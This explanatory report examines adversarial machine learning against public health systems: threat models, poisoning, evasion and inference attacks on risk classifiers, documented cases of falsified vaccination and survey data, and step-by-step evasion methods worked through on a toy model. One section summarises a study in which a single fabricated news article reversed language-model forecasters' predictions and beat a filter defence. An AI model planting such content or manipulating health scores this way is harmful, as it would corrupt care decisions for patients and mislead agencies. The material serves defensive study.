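# Adversarial machine learning against data-driven public health systems

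## What is a data-driven public health system, and where can it be attacked?

Public health is the branch of medicine and government that tracks disease in whole populations, tries to prevent it, and looks for people who need help before they fall seriously ill. A data-driven public health system does part of this work with statistical models fitted to records about people. Some of these models are used to detect outbreaks. Others are health-risk classifiers, which turn one person's data into a probability or category of health risk. A health service uses the result to decide whom to call, screen or visit.

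Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit a model's dependence on data, and of defences against them. An attacker might change the inputs to a trained model to get the result they want (evasion), corrupt its training data (poisoning), or use its outputs to learn private facts about people (inference). Which attacks are possible in a given system depends on who handles the data, when they handle it, and what they can see of the model's output.

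### Systems in use

In north-east London, the National Health Service (NHS) uses a model to identify residents likely to need emergency care, so that trained coaches can phone them beforehand. *AI for Urgent and Emergency Care in North East London* (Hunt, Lloyd-Jukes and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that covers 2.5 million residents and uses models trained locally on routine healthcare data. Clinicians screen the people the model identifies, and those who pass can choose to enrol. UCLPartners, which helps run the programme, reports in *Using AI to reach people before they hit crisis point* that the programme has supported more than 5,000 people so far, across all seven boroughs.

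Sources differ slightly on what the model predicts. *AI-identified clinical coaching in urgent and emergency care*, from THIS Institute, the Cambridge research centre evaluating the scheme, says the model uses hospital data to find people likely to seek urgent or emergency care in the next six months. The research summary in the Health Research Authority's *Investigating AI-identified clinical coaching (version 1.0)* gives a narrower target, multiple unplanned nights in hospital. The difference matters because the target determines which hospital records serve as the "right answers" when engineers train the model. The scheme may also have real effects on patients. Hunt and colleagues report a provisional 25% reduction in bed days among people who had the coaching, but this is the programme team's own interim figure and the independent evaluation is still under way.

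Home-care staff in England use a different tool, from the company Cera, to predict falls. According to an NHS England statement quoted by Computer Weekly, its inputs include heart rate and temperature, and it alerts health professionals to people at risk. NHS England's *Nationwide roll out of artificial intelligence tool that predicts falls and viruses* (2025) announced the national roll-out, which followed a trial in July 2023.

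Other systems score places and periods instead of people. According to Nextgov/FCW's *The CDC placed early bets on AI* (2025), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the National Syndromic Surveillance Program, which collects de-identified patient data from thousands of emergency departments. CDC says machine learning algorithms search the symptom data for patterns that may indicate an outbreak. The World Health Organization (WHO) has an equivalent system for public information, which had users in 120 countries by the end of 2025, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. Much of its data is public, so in principle anyone who can publish online can add to its input.

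Adoption is still limited, and many of the models that researchers attack in studies have no counterpart in use. According to *The State of AI in Public Health*, by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), a third of US state and territorial health agencies do not report using AI, and most are still experimenting with it on administrative tasks. THIS Institute reported in 2026 that most risk prediction tools developed for general practice never reach GP surgeries.

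### From record to phone call

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early attempt to organize the field, treats the whole data pipeline as the attack surface, not just the model. In this view, an attacker can interfere with data collection, data processing, the model itself, or the output before it reaches whoever acts on it.

The first stage is **collection**. Traditional disease surveillance relies on health facilities, laboratory tests and case reports (Mendes, Mendes and colleagues, 2025, *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*). Newer systems add surveys, phone apps and wearable sensors, and *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2020) also lists genomic, environmental and social media data. These sources differ greatly in how many people and machines handle the data. A laboratory result involves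 a sample, a machine and a technician, while a survey answer comes straight from the person it describes and often nobody checks it.

**Cleaning** turns this material into a table with one row per person. Engineers link records from different places, convert units, delete duplicates and decide what to do about blanks. A single rule applies to every row. If a rule fills in blank smoking fields as "non-smoker", smokers who skipped the question look healthier than they are.

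**Training** fits the model to past cases whose outcome is known. **Scoring** runs the trained model on current residents. (Engineers often call this step "inference", which can be confused with inference attacks.) In the **action** stage, staff phone the people with high scores. In north-east London, a clinician reviews people before they are phoned, but only those the model has already picked out. This kind of screening can catch someone who should not be on the list, but not someone who was left off because their score was too low.

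After some months the service may **retrain** its model on newer records, including those of people it has already helped. If coaching keeps some high-risk people out of hospital, a model carelessly retrained on their records will underestimate the risk for similar people, even if no one attacks the system.

### A worked example

Suppose that a health service wants to phone residents who are likely to have an unplanned hospital admission in the next six months. The service, the weights and the people here are all hypothetical. Its classifier uses four fields and computes a number called the logit:

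logit = −6.5 + 0.05 × age + 0.10 × BMI + 1.0 if the person smokes + 0.5 × emergency visits last year

BMI, or body mass index, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A second formula squeezes the logit, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

Here e is about 2.718. The service phones everyone who scores above the decision threshold of 0.5. A logit of 0 gives a score of exactly 0.5, so the service phones everyone with a positive logit.

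A smoker aged 60 with a BMI of 30 and two emergency visits last year has a logit of −6.5 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.223, the score is 1 / 1.223, or 0.82, and the service phones them. A non-smoker aged 45 with a BMI of 26 and no visits has a logit of −6.5 + 2.25 + 2.6 = −1.65 and a score of 0.16, so the service does not phone them.

This model is a logistic regression. It is far simpler than a neural network, which is useful here because anyone can see how much each field adds to the logit. Smoking adds as much as two emergency visits or 20 years of age.

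| Field | Contribution for the 60-year-old | Usual source | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.05 × 60 = 3.0 | Registration record | Registration staff, a records administrator; the patient only with false papers or a false online entry |
| BMI | 0.10 × 30 = 3.0 | Clinic measurement, survey or app | The patient if self-reported; otherwise clinic staff; the maker of the scales or app |
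| Smoker | 1.0 | The patient's own answer | The patient; the clinician who enters the answer |
| Emergency visits | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | Hospital activity data | Hospital coding staff; whoever links hospital records to residents; the patient, by going or staying away |

A contractor who runs the cleaning software could change all four at once for everybody. The service also needs the hospital's record of who was later admitted for training, and patients can influence that record much less than their answer about smoking.

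### How training sets the weights, and how to judge the result

The service would learn weights such as 0.05 and 1.0 from records of past residents. Each record would contain the four fields and a label, which is 1 if the person had an unplanned admission in the following six months and 0 if not. Training starts with initial weights, compares the resulting scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap.

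The loss measures that gap. Cross-entropy, a common choice for classifiers, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For the 60-year-old with a score of 0.82, the loss is −ln(0.82), about 0.20, if an admission followed. If none did, the model had given that outcome a probability of only 0.18, and the loss is −ln(0.18), about 1.71. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over all the records. Each record therefore has a small effect on the weights, which makes poisoning possible. Many inference attacks rely on the fact that the loss tends to be lower on records used in training than on new ones.

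Engineers then check the model on a test set of records kept out of training. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 people, 100 of whom had an admission. The classifier flags 150 people, including 60 of those 100. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags by mistake, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Even with a false positive rate of 10%, 90 of the 150 phone calls go to people who would not have been admitted, because non-cases outnumber cases nine to one.

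Raising the threshold reduces wasted calls but misses more real cases. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three people who were admitted scored 0.82, 0.60 and 0.30, and two who were not admitted scored 0.50 and 0.16. The admitted person has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

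The same measures apply to attacks, because an attacker who tries to tell which records were in the training data also gets true positives and false positives.

Good test results are weak evidence that a model is safe under attack. As Papernot and colleagues point out, the usual guarantees concern the average error over data drawn from the same source as the training data. A model can do well on average and still be badly wrong about rare combinations, such as a 22-year-old with nine emergency visits, because such people are too few to affect the average much. An attacker can deliberately search for these combinations.

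### Threat models

A classifier can be judged secure only against a specified attacker. A threat model describes that attacker's goal, knowledge, capability (what they can change) and access (what they can observe).

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's entry for it showed no later edition in December 2026. The taxonomy sorts attackers' goals by the kind of damage. An availability breakdown makes the system useless to its legitimate users, an integrity violation makes it produce the results the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model.

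The main distinction in attackers' knowledge is between white-box attackers, who can see the model's parameters (here, the five numbers in the formula), and black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and might know which fields the model uses but not their weights. Vassilev and colleagues single out healthcare as an area where knowing the fields matters. This knowledge is also easy to get, since anyone who sees a question about smoking on the questionnaire can tell that smoking is one of the fields.

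They list six capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of the inputs at scoring time, control of source code, the ability to query the model, and a restriction they call "label limit", under which the attacker cannot set the labels of training records. For public health, it helps to consider separately what a query returns, because this varies so much. A web calculator might return 0.82, a clinic letter might read "high risk", and a resident of north-east London learns only whether a coach phoned.

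With a model this simple, generous black-box access can reveal as much as white-box access. The logit is ln(score / (1 − score)), so anyone who sees an exact score can calculate it. If an attacker submits an invented person to the web calculator, then resubmits that person with only the smoking answer changed, the logit moves by 1.0, which is the smoking weight. The formula has five unknown numbers, so an attacker can find them all with five well-chosen queries, which is called model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers first showed model extraction on commercial prediction services, with logistic regression among the models they copied, and that it is often a step towards stronger attacks.

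Without the web calculator, a resident would find the system much harder to attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to an online service, but a resident who gets at most one phone call each time the health service refreshes its list cannot. Researchers still often assume white-box access because they want to know how a system holds up in the worst case, so their success rates don't estimate what a resident with a survey form could do.

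Threat models for the example classifier can differ widely, as two possible attackers show. A resident who wants the coaching has an integrity goal and can change one or two fields in one record, without knowing the weights. The contractor who runs the cleaning software can read the weights, alter thousands of records and see every score. Having a nurse measure BMI in person would stop the resident but not the contractor.

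### Where the attacks fall on the pipeline

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces text or images. Health-risk classifiers are predictive AI, where the main division is between the training and deployment stages.

Evasion happens at deployment. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters its input, either at collection (a false survey answer) or during processing (an edited row). Poisoning happens during training, usually through the data and sometimes through the model directly. Direct tampering is a particular worry in federated learning, where several hospitals train one model by sharing model updates instead of records, because a dishonest participant can send a harmful update. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. The attacker plants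 the pattern in the training data and later presents it in an input at deployment.

Retraining blurs this division. A false smoking answer changes one person's score today. If the service keeps the answer and retrains on it next year, it also affects the weights used to score everyone else. One record among hundreds of thousands will hardly change those weights, but an attacker can use this route without breaking into the system. In the real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe, which involved a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware detection service, the attackers relied on models that kept updating after release.

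Inference attacks exploit the system's outputs. NIST calls them privacy attacks, and they include membership inference, which tries to determine whether a person's record was in the training data, and attribute inference, which tries to determine an unknown fact about a person, such as whether they smoke. The attacker alters nothing and may look like an ordinary user. If the health service publishes the model for download, the attacker can work on a private copy that the service can't monitor.

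The research does not cover these attacks evenly. Health records are mostly tables. For tabular data, Vassilev and colleagues cite poisoning attacks on healthcare models and privacy attacks on health data, but their example of evasion comes from finance. Much of the best-known work on evasion concerns images, in which an attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. The example classifier uses only four fields, so changes may be easier to notice, especially for a nurse who knows the patient.

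### Hacking, mistakes and drift

A public health model can fail in many ways that don't involve adversarial machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computer platform to conventional cybersecurity, and they also exclude design flaws that make a model inaccurate when nobody is attacking it. Ransomware that locks a hospital's servers is ordinary hacking, and so is stealing the patient database, because the thief gets the records directly and doesn't need to infer anything from a model. But one incident can involve both kinds of attack. If someone breaks into the database and secretly changes the admission labels, the break-in is an ordinary intrusion, and it becomes a poisoning attack when a model is next trained on those labels.

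An honest mistake can produce the same numbers as an attack. Suppose a clinic enters the 45-year-old's weight in pounds where the form expects kilograms. The BMI of 26 becomes 57, the logit rises from −1.65 to about 1.48, and the score jumps from 0.16 to 0.81. A resident who lied about their weight to get the coaching could produce the same score. A range check on BMI would catch both the mistake and the lie, so ordinary data quality work also provides some protection against attackers.

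Population drift is a change in the people, or in how services record them, after training. Qayyum and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which models trained on older data were worse at predicting death and length of stay in later years. In the example, a new walk-in clinic might draw people away from the emergency department. The 60-year-old is as ill as before but now has no emergency visits on record, so the logit falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the score falls to 0.62. Someone nearer the threshold would drop off the call list.

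Drift and attacks are mathematically similar. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to a mismatch, created on purpose by the attacker, between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Either drift or an attack can therefore set off an alarm for unusual data, and the alarm does not distinguish between them. If reported smoking falls by half in one district, the cause might be a successful anti-smoking campaign, a reworded question or a coordinated effort to mislead, and someone has to investigate to find out which.

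## Who has a reason to feed false data to public health systems, and does it happen?

People do put false data into public health systems. Documented examples range from false survey answers about masks to records of thousands of vaccinations that never happened. The motives are mostly ordinary, such as avoiding a fine, getting a child into school or earning more from a patient. No confirmed case has turned up of an optimised machine-learning attack, in which software searches for the change most likely to fool a model, against a public health model in real use. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack would look much like the honest mistakes and drift that occur in any health dataset.

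### What people say about themselves

Su, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology*, write that people misreport their own behaviour to avoid penalties, to keep access to work or benefits, or because they distrust the authorities. People have similar reasons to lie to the example classifier. A non-smoker who wants a call from a coach could claim to smoke, and a smoker who fears that an insurer will see the form could deny smoking.

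Kenya began requiring masks in public in April 2020, with harsh fines for offenders, and people there reported wearing masks far more often than observers saw them worn. *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya* (Jakubowski, Egger and colleagues, 2021) draws on phone interviews with 1,960 people about 6,225 outings and on observations of 9,533 people in villages and markets. Interviewees admitted to going without a mask on 12% of outings, while staff saw no mask on 90% of the people they watched.

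Su and colleagues cite this as a national study, but it covered one subcounty near the Ugandan border. The people interviewed and the people observed were separate samples, so the study can't show that any particular person lied. Almost 70% of those interviewed were women, compared with about 40% of those observed. Truthful answers of "sometimes" could explain only a little of the gap, since people claimed to *always* wear a mask on 76% of outings and the staff saw only 5% wearing one correctly. *Evaluation of a national program to distribute free face masks in Uganda* describes a similar mismatch. At the start of that study, observers saw 0.5% of people wearing a mask over the mouth and nose, while most people said by phone that they always or sometimes wore one.

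Neither result shows why people gave these answers. They may have feared a fine or wanted to seem considerate. Answers about vaccination are more accurate. Su and colleagues put misreporting at about 5–15% and attribute it to reporting delays, incomplete registries and misclassification, all of which can happen without anyone lying.

Paid online surveys create a different motive. If a health agency pays for each completed questionnaire, someone can earn money by filling it in many times or writing a program (a bot) to do so. This person doesn't care about the result, but random answers can still distort it. Suppose 2% of honest respondents have a rare condition, and 5% of all responses come from bots that tick yes or no at random. The survey will show a rate of 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%, more than double the true rate.

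### Misreporting as a game

Statisticians can often correct random errors by reweighting the answers. Lies told for a reward are harder to correct, because the amount of lying changes with the reward. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) argues for models that include people's changing behaviour and treat surveillance as part of the system. Su and colleagues do this with a signalling game, in which a sender knows something and chooses what to say, and a receiver sees only the message and decides what to believe.

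In this model, people report their vaccination and masking status to a public health authority. Each person is vaccinated or not and wears a mask or not, and can report any of the four combinations, truthfully or not. People who are vaccinated and wear a mask have no reason to lie. For the rest, a false claim of vaccination is worth 1.0 and a false claim of masking 0.5, in arbitrary units.

If these rewards were the only consideration, everyone who broke the rules would lie. Su and colleagues add two assumptions that make lying less attractive. A lie is worth less when the disease is spreading fast, because closures and restrictions hurt everybody, and the population places some value on the authority understanding it correctly. The second assumption would be odd for one person filling in a form, but it makes more sense for the population as a whole, which is how they define the sender.

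The game has three kinds of equilibrium, meaning a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy:

- In a **separating** equilibrium, everyone who answers tells the truth, so the authority can read the real vaccination and masking rates from the reports.
- In a **pooling** equilibrium, everyone claims to be vaccinated and masked. The reports then contain no information, and the authority is left with what it believed beforehand and the hospital figures.
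- In a **partial pooling** equilibrium, some people lie and some don't. People who break one rule lie with probability α, and people who break both always claim to comply fully.

The value of α settles where lying and honesty pay equally well:

α = I × e^(−aR) / (λ × (1 − q))

I is the reward for a false masking claim, and R is the average number of people each case infects under current measures. The constant a determines how quickly the reward shrinks as the epidemic worsens, and λ is the weight on being understood. The term q is the authority's estimate of the chance that someone who claims full compliance is vaccinated but unmasked. With the default settings of I = 0.5, a = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, and assuming R = 2.5 and q = 0.1, α is about 0.8, so about eight in ten vaccinated but unmasked people lie. A larger reward raises that share, and a larger λ lowers it.

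Complete honesty is better understood as a benchmark than a prediction. The algebra in the appendix implies that someone can always gain by lying if falsely claiming to wear a mask brings any benefit, and in the simulation it does.

### How hospital counts check the reports

The authority also knows how many people are in hospital, which nobody can change by lying in a survey. Each week it uses a model of the disease to predict the number of hospital cases from the reported vaccination and masking rates, then compares the prediction with the real number. If people have exaggerated their compliance, the prediction will be too low. When the squared error passes a set limit, the authority adjusts its recommended levels of vaccination and masking in the direction that reduces the error.

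The authority also uses the hospital figures to judge how far to trust each message. Its belief that a message came from a given type of person is proportional to the product of three things: how often that type sends the message, how common the type was thought to be, and a factor that shrinks as the hospital numbers implied by that type diverge from the real ones.

Suppose the authority initially believes that 40% of people comply fully and that half of the others falsely claim to. A claim of full compliance gets a weight of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for being true and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for being false, so the authority estimates a 57% chance that it is true. Now suppose hospitals are much fuller than they would be if such claims were true, and the penalty for this mismatch halves the first weight. The chance falls to 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. If everyone who doesn't comply fully lies, the weights before any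 penalty are 0.4 and 0.6, so a claim leaves the authority's estimate at 40%.

This check works on totals, so it can show that a district has exaggerated its masking, but it can't identify the people who did so and would not correct any one person's risk score.

### What the simulation found

Su and colleagues simulated 10,000 people over 26 weeks and ran each scenario 100 times. They assumed that 30% of people never answer. They counted the epidemic as under control once R fell below 1, meaning that each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

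| Equilibrium | Week of control, low start (vaccination rate 0.05, masking rate 0.10) | Week of control, high start (both rates 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Separating | 17 | 5 |
| Partial pooling | 24 | 9 |
| Pooling | Not within 26 weeks | 18 |

A separate comparison in the same paper gives week 22 for partial pooling with the low start, without explaining the difference. In that comparison, an authority that ignored the reports and varied its recommendations at random never got control, and hospital cases peaked more than 50% higher.

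Su and colleagues conclude that a well-designed policy can control an epidemic even when dishonesty is pervasive, but their results support this only for the high start. The simulation also feeds the recommended vaccination and masking rates directly into the disease model, so people who lie about wearing masks still, in effect, follow the advice to wear them. A population that ignored the advice would presumably do worse.

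In Su and colleagues' separating case, raising the share of people who don't answer delayed control of the outbreak by almost seven weeks, while changing the rewards for lying delayed it by about two. The authority could tolerate the least lying early in the outbreak, when few people were vaccinated or masked.

They then tested the method on weekly US vaccination and hospital figures, with artificial distortions added to the reports. When the misreporting depended on people's risk, the method reduced the error in estimated vaccination by about 72% compared with the best alternative. The reduction was 34% for persistent distortions and 21% for coordinated ones. With random errors that averaged to zero, simpler methods did about as well. When the bias drifted over time, methods that treated the raw reports as accurate did better. The paper doesn't explain why, but a correction based on earlier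 misreporting could easily be wrong after the bias changes.

These tests show that the method can undo the kinds of distortion it was designed for, but not how common those distortions are. As further support, Su and colleagues point out that the spread of COVID-19 misinformation online was highly concentrated, but who shares false posts is weak evidence of who lies to a vaccination survey.

### False entries by professionals

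The hospital check also works only if the hospital's records haven't been falsified. Health workers can write directly into official records, and in New York State some have written thousands of false entries.

The largest case involved a Long Island midwife who gave children homeopathic pellets and recorded them as vaccinated. The state counted 12,449 fake immunisations for roughly 1,500 school-aged patients (CNN, 2024). Newsday reports that the false entries began in 2019 and that the state cut off the midwife's access to its immunisation registry in December 2022. In July 2026 the state fined Julie DeVuono, a former nurse practitioner, $544,000 for false registry entries about 162 children (Chayes, 2026). DeVuono had pleaded guilty in 2023 to selling fake COVID-19 vaccination cards. In a letter published by the New York State Senate, a senator warned that one such card operation on Long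 Island might have put thousands of fake records into the state and New York City registries.

School vaccination requirements can create a motive to falsify records. New York requires vaccinations for school and stopped accepting religious exemptions in 2019. Newsday, reporting on a nurse who provided fake records for about 116 children, quotes the view that the end of non-medical exemptions created a market for fake records.

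Simple computer checks can catch some of the alleged fraud. Olson (2026), in *NYS Health Department bars 21 providers from vaccinating kids amid fraud crackdown*, describes a nurse who reported using the same five-dose vial 154 times and a doctor who reported vaccines with identifying numbers that didn't exist. More careful fraud is harder to find, and a vaccine law specialist told Olson that the known cases are almost certainly only a fraction of the total. The 21 providers are suspects, and the state has never filed administrative charges against most of those on its list. Those who spoke to Olson denied falsifying records.

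These are documented cases of insiders corrupting public health data, and stronger passwords would not have stopped them, because the state had given them access. Nothing suggests that they were targeting a machine-learning model, but their false entries could still damage one. A model that uses the registry to find places at risk of measles would count these children as protected, and if it were trained on the same records, it could also underestimate how well the vaccine works. The damage would be greatest where many of the families live close together, even if the false entries were a tiny share of the registry.

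### Payment for recorded illness

The best-known argument that medical models will attract attackers is also about money. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) start from the US billing system, in which doctors and hospitals send insurers codes for the treatment they provided. Providers want larger payments than insurers want to make. Insurers increasingly use machine learning to look for fraud, so a provider who changes the codes is already changing a model's inputs to get a better output.

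Some providers upcode, which means they bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Finlayson and colleagues call the practice rampant. Other billing choices are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity not to bill for "metabolic syndrome", because insurers were likely to refuse, and to bill instead for its component diseases, such as high blood pressure, which the patients did have.

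Finlayson and colleagues expected this behaviour to escalate. They imagined an insurer that pays to remove a mole only if an image classifier calls it malignant. Fraudsters might send in pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer began checking whose mole it was, they might send the right picture with changes too small to see. For billing codes, software could search for the combination that pays most or is least likely to be refused. A doctor might also manipulate an algorithm to help a patient, by adding a certain phrase to a record so that it approves a painkiller the patient badly needs.

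They acknowledged that nobody had yet found such advanced attacks in health care. Finlayson didn't expect attackers to sabotage diagnoses to hurt people. "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," he says in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). In the same article, he calls existing billing games "proto-adversarial".

The New York cases fit the first half of this argument, because people with a motive and access to the records did falsify them. The escalation has not yet appeared in any confirmed case. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes successful experiments but names drug companies and healthcare providers only as possible users of such techniques. One likely reason is that crude methods still work, since a nurse who can type a false vaccination into a registry does not need an algorithm. If that is right, better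 checks on crude fraud could make sophisticated attacks more attractive, as in the example of the mole.

Insurers have a similar motive when they are paid according to their members' recorded risk. In Medicare Advantage, the US scheme in which private insurers cover mainly older people, the government pays more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. An insurer therefore gains if doctors record every possible diagnosis, true or exaggerated. A health-risk classifier trained on those records would learn patterns that reflect what the government pays for as well as illness.

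### Governments and outbreaks

A government might want to hide an outbreak to protect trade and tourism, or invent one to embarrass a rival. *Weaponizing Digital Health Intelligence*, a January 2020 paper by Margaret Bourdeaux and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, describes these motives and past cases. China concealed its SARS outbreak, and WHO rebuked Tanzania over suspicions that it was hiding Ebola cases. Neither case required hacking, because governments already control the reporting of their own outbreaks.

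Russia's cover-up of doping at the Sochi Olympics comes closer to a technical attack. It involved breaking into laboratories to alter urine samples and changing digital laboratory reports. The cover-up concerned athletes, not public health, but it shows that a state has been willing to falsify laboratory data.

The rest of the Belfer Center paper describes scenarios. During a real epidemic, a hostile state might change negative test results to positive, or block access to case data and then accuse officials of hiding it. A state might also delete evidence of its own cases. Bourdeaux and colleagues think that inventing a whole outbreak would be harder, because there would be no patients. Su and colleagues build much the same check into their game. A short panic would be easier to cause, for example through BioWatch, a US programme that tests the air in 30 cities for biological weapons. BioWatch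 kept its data on a poorly secured website, and the authorities would have to act on a positive result before anyone fell ill.

States also have reasons not to attack these systems. Diseases cross borders, so a government that disrupts its neighbour's surveillance puts its own population at risk, and other countries might retaliate if they found out. As of January 2020, Bourdeaux and colleagues knew of no attack on the core data systems used in health emergencies. That was almost seven years ago, before nearly all of the COVID-19 pandemic, so it is weak evidence about the present.

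None of these scenarios requires an attack designed around a particular model. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), which studies that kind of attack, concludes that false observations could manipulate machine-learning weather forecasts, and that the technique suits well-resourced attackers such as states better than ordinary criminals. The attack depends on access to the forecasting model, and many leading weather models are public. Without access, an attacker would need many trial queries, but a weather service produces only one forecast per time step. An outbreak detector that updates once a day and keeps its model private would be hard to attack for the same reason, unless the attacker could build a close enough copy of the model.

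### Fake news for forecasting systems

Attackers may not need access to a system if it uses news reports. WHO's system for monitoring public information takes in material that anyone can publish, and forecasters increasingly use language models that search for news before giving a probability. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested what happens when one of the articles is fake. Their questions were about share prices, sports, politics and economic data, not public health.

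Zhang and Stadie consider an attacker who knows only the question and publishes one plausible article about an invented event. When they gave the article directly to the language model, the model reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way, and 74% of those on prediction-market questions. Some of these reversals were chance, since 17% also reversed when the stock questions were rerun without a fake article. But the fake article changed 64% of stock decisions, compared with 22% for a genuine article in the same position.

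In real use, a forecasting system would first have to find the fake article. A simple forecaster that searched once found it in 17% of runs on stock questions. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from published descriptions. These systems forecast well partly because they make many different searches, and they found the fake article in 88% and 90% of runs. On political questions, the two systems reversed 63% and 74% of opposing forecasts after finding the article through their own searches, compared with 31% for the simple forecaster.

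When asked to spot the fake, the models flagged 98% of the fabricated articles but also 46% of the genuine ones, because they had no way to check recent events. Outbreak reports are hard to verify for the same reason in their first days, when few other sources can confirm them. An agency also wouldn't notice the attack by tracking accuracy. The fake article improved forecasts when the attacker happened to be right and worsened them when the attacker was wrong, so average accuracy barely changed.

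Two defences did better when combined. One uses a model to filter out suspicious passages, and the other splits the archive into parts, makes a separate forecast from each and takes the median. Together they withstood four fake articles but failed against sixteen. They also changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack, and discarded 39% of the genuine news. A health agency that keeps its own archive of reports could use both, but one whose system searches the open web could use only the filter. Zhang and Stadie defeated the filter by changing a single figure in a genuine article.

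## How can altered inputs change a person's risk score?

Evasion attacks alter a model's inputs to change one person's score, using a calculation or an automated search to choose the changes. People who lie on a health survey also alter a model's inputs, but they do so by guesswork, and if enough of them lie, they distort an agency's totals. A calculation or search can find combinations of changes that a human liar would never think of, though many of these would be impossible to make in practice.

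### The cheapest change that works

Suppose that the 60-year-old smoker from the worked example, who scores 0.82, doesn't want the health service to phone. Many different changes to the record would bring the score down to 0.5, and an attacker wants the cheapest. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, write the problem as a search for a change δ to a record x such that:

M(x + δ) ≠ y, x + δ satisfies T, and Cost(δ) ≤ B

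M is the model, and y is the correct answer, which here is "phone this person". T is the set of rules a record must satisfy, and B is the most the attacker will spend.

The smallest change that works depends on how the attacker measures size. To compare a year of age with a point of BMI, researchers often divide each field by its standard deviation, which measures how much the field varies between people. Suppose the standard deviations are 15 years of age, 5 points of BMI, 0.4 for smoking (coded as 0 or 1) and 1 emergency visit. Moving one standard deviation then shifts the logit by 0.75 for age, 0.5 for BMI, 0.4 for smoking and 0.5 for visits, and the logit has to fall by 1.5 in total.

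| What the attacker keeps small | Usual name | Cheapest change |
|---|---|---|
| The largest change in any field | ℓ∞ norm | About 0.70 standard deviations in every field |
| The straight-line distance | ℓ2 norm | 1.36 standard deviations overall, with age changing most |
| The sum of all the changes | ℓ1 norm | 2 standard deviations in age alone, or 30 years |
| The number of fields changed | ℓ0 norm | One field: age lower by 30 years, or BMI by 15 points |

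Ben-Tov and colleagues combine the first and last of these measures because a real attacker has to consider both the size and the number of edits.

### Following the gradient

A white-box attacker can use the gradient to calculate which way to change each field. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each field increases. The attacker changes the input to increase the loss, which training reduced by adjusting the weights. In a logistic regression, the gradient for a field is (score − label) × weight. If the 60-year-old, whose score is 0.82, has a label of 1, each gradient is −0.18 times a positive weight, so lowering any of the four fields raises the loss.

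The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in that direction:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient)

The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, so every field moves by the same amount ε. With ε set at 0.7 standard deviations, the attack does this:

| Field | Before | After | Effect on logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 49.5 | −0.525 |
| BMI | 30 | 26.5 | −0.350 |
| Smoker | 1 | 0.72 | −0.280 |
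| Emergency visits | 2 | 1.3 | −0.350 |
| **Logit** | **1.5** | **−0.005** | **−1.505** |

The score is now 0.499, and the service doesn't phone.

One step is enough here because each field always has the same effect on the logit. In a neural network the effect of one field depends on the others, so the gradient is reliable only close to the current record and a long step can go wrong. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps instead:

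next x = Π(x + η × sign(gradient at x))

Here η is the length of a step. The function Π moves any value that is too far from the original back to the limit, and the attack recalculates the gradient before each step. A third method, the Carlini–Wagner attack, sets no fixed limit on the change. It minimises the sum of a penalty for the size of the change and a measure of how far the model is from giving the wrong answer.

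### Searching from scores or labels alone

A black-box attacker can't calculate the gradient, but one who sees numeric scores can estimate it by changing one field slightly at a time, as in model extraction. Zeroth-order optimisation works this way. Diagnosis codes can't be changed slightly, so a program tries replacing whole codes and keeps the substitutions that move the score most. A genetic search keeps a set of altered records, combines the best ones and randomly changes the results. Both searches also work on models built from decision trees, such as random forests and XGBoost, whose scores move in jumps and have no useful gradient.

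Some attacks need only yes-or-no answers. Suppose the attacker knows that the service phones the 60-year-old but not the 45-year-old with a BMI of 26. A record halfway between them has an age of 52.5, a BMI of 28, a smoking value midway between smoker and non-smoker, and one visit. Its logit is −0.075, so the service wouldn't phone. The boundary must therefore lie in the half nearer the 60-year-old, and the next query splits that half. Ten queries locate the crossing point, 48% of the way from the 60-year-old to the 45-year-old, to within a tenth of a percent. HopSkipJump, a well-known attack of this type, then tests nearby points to estimate the boundary's direction and follows it towards the original record.

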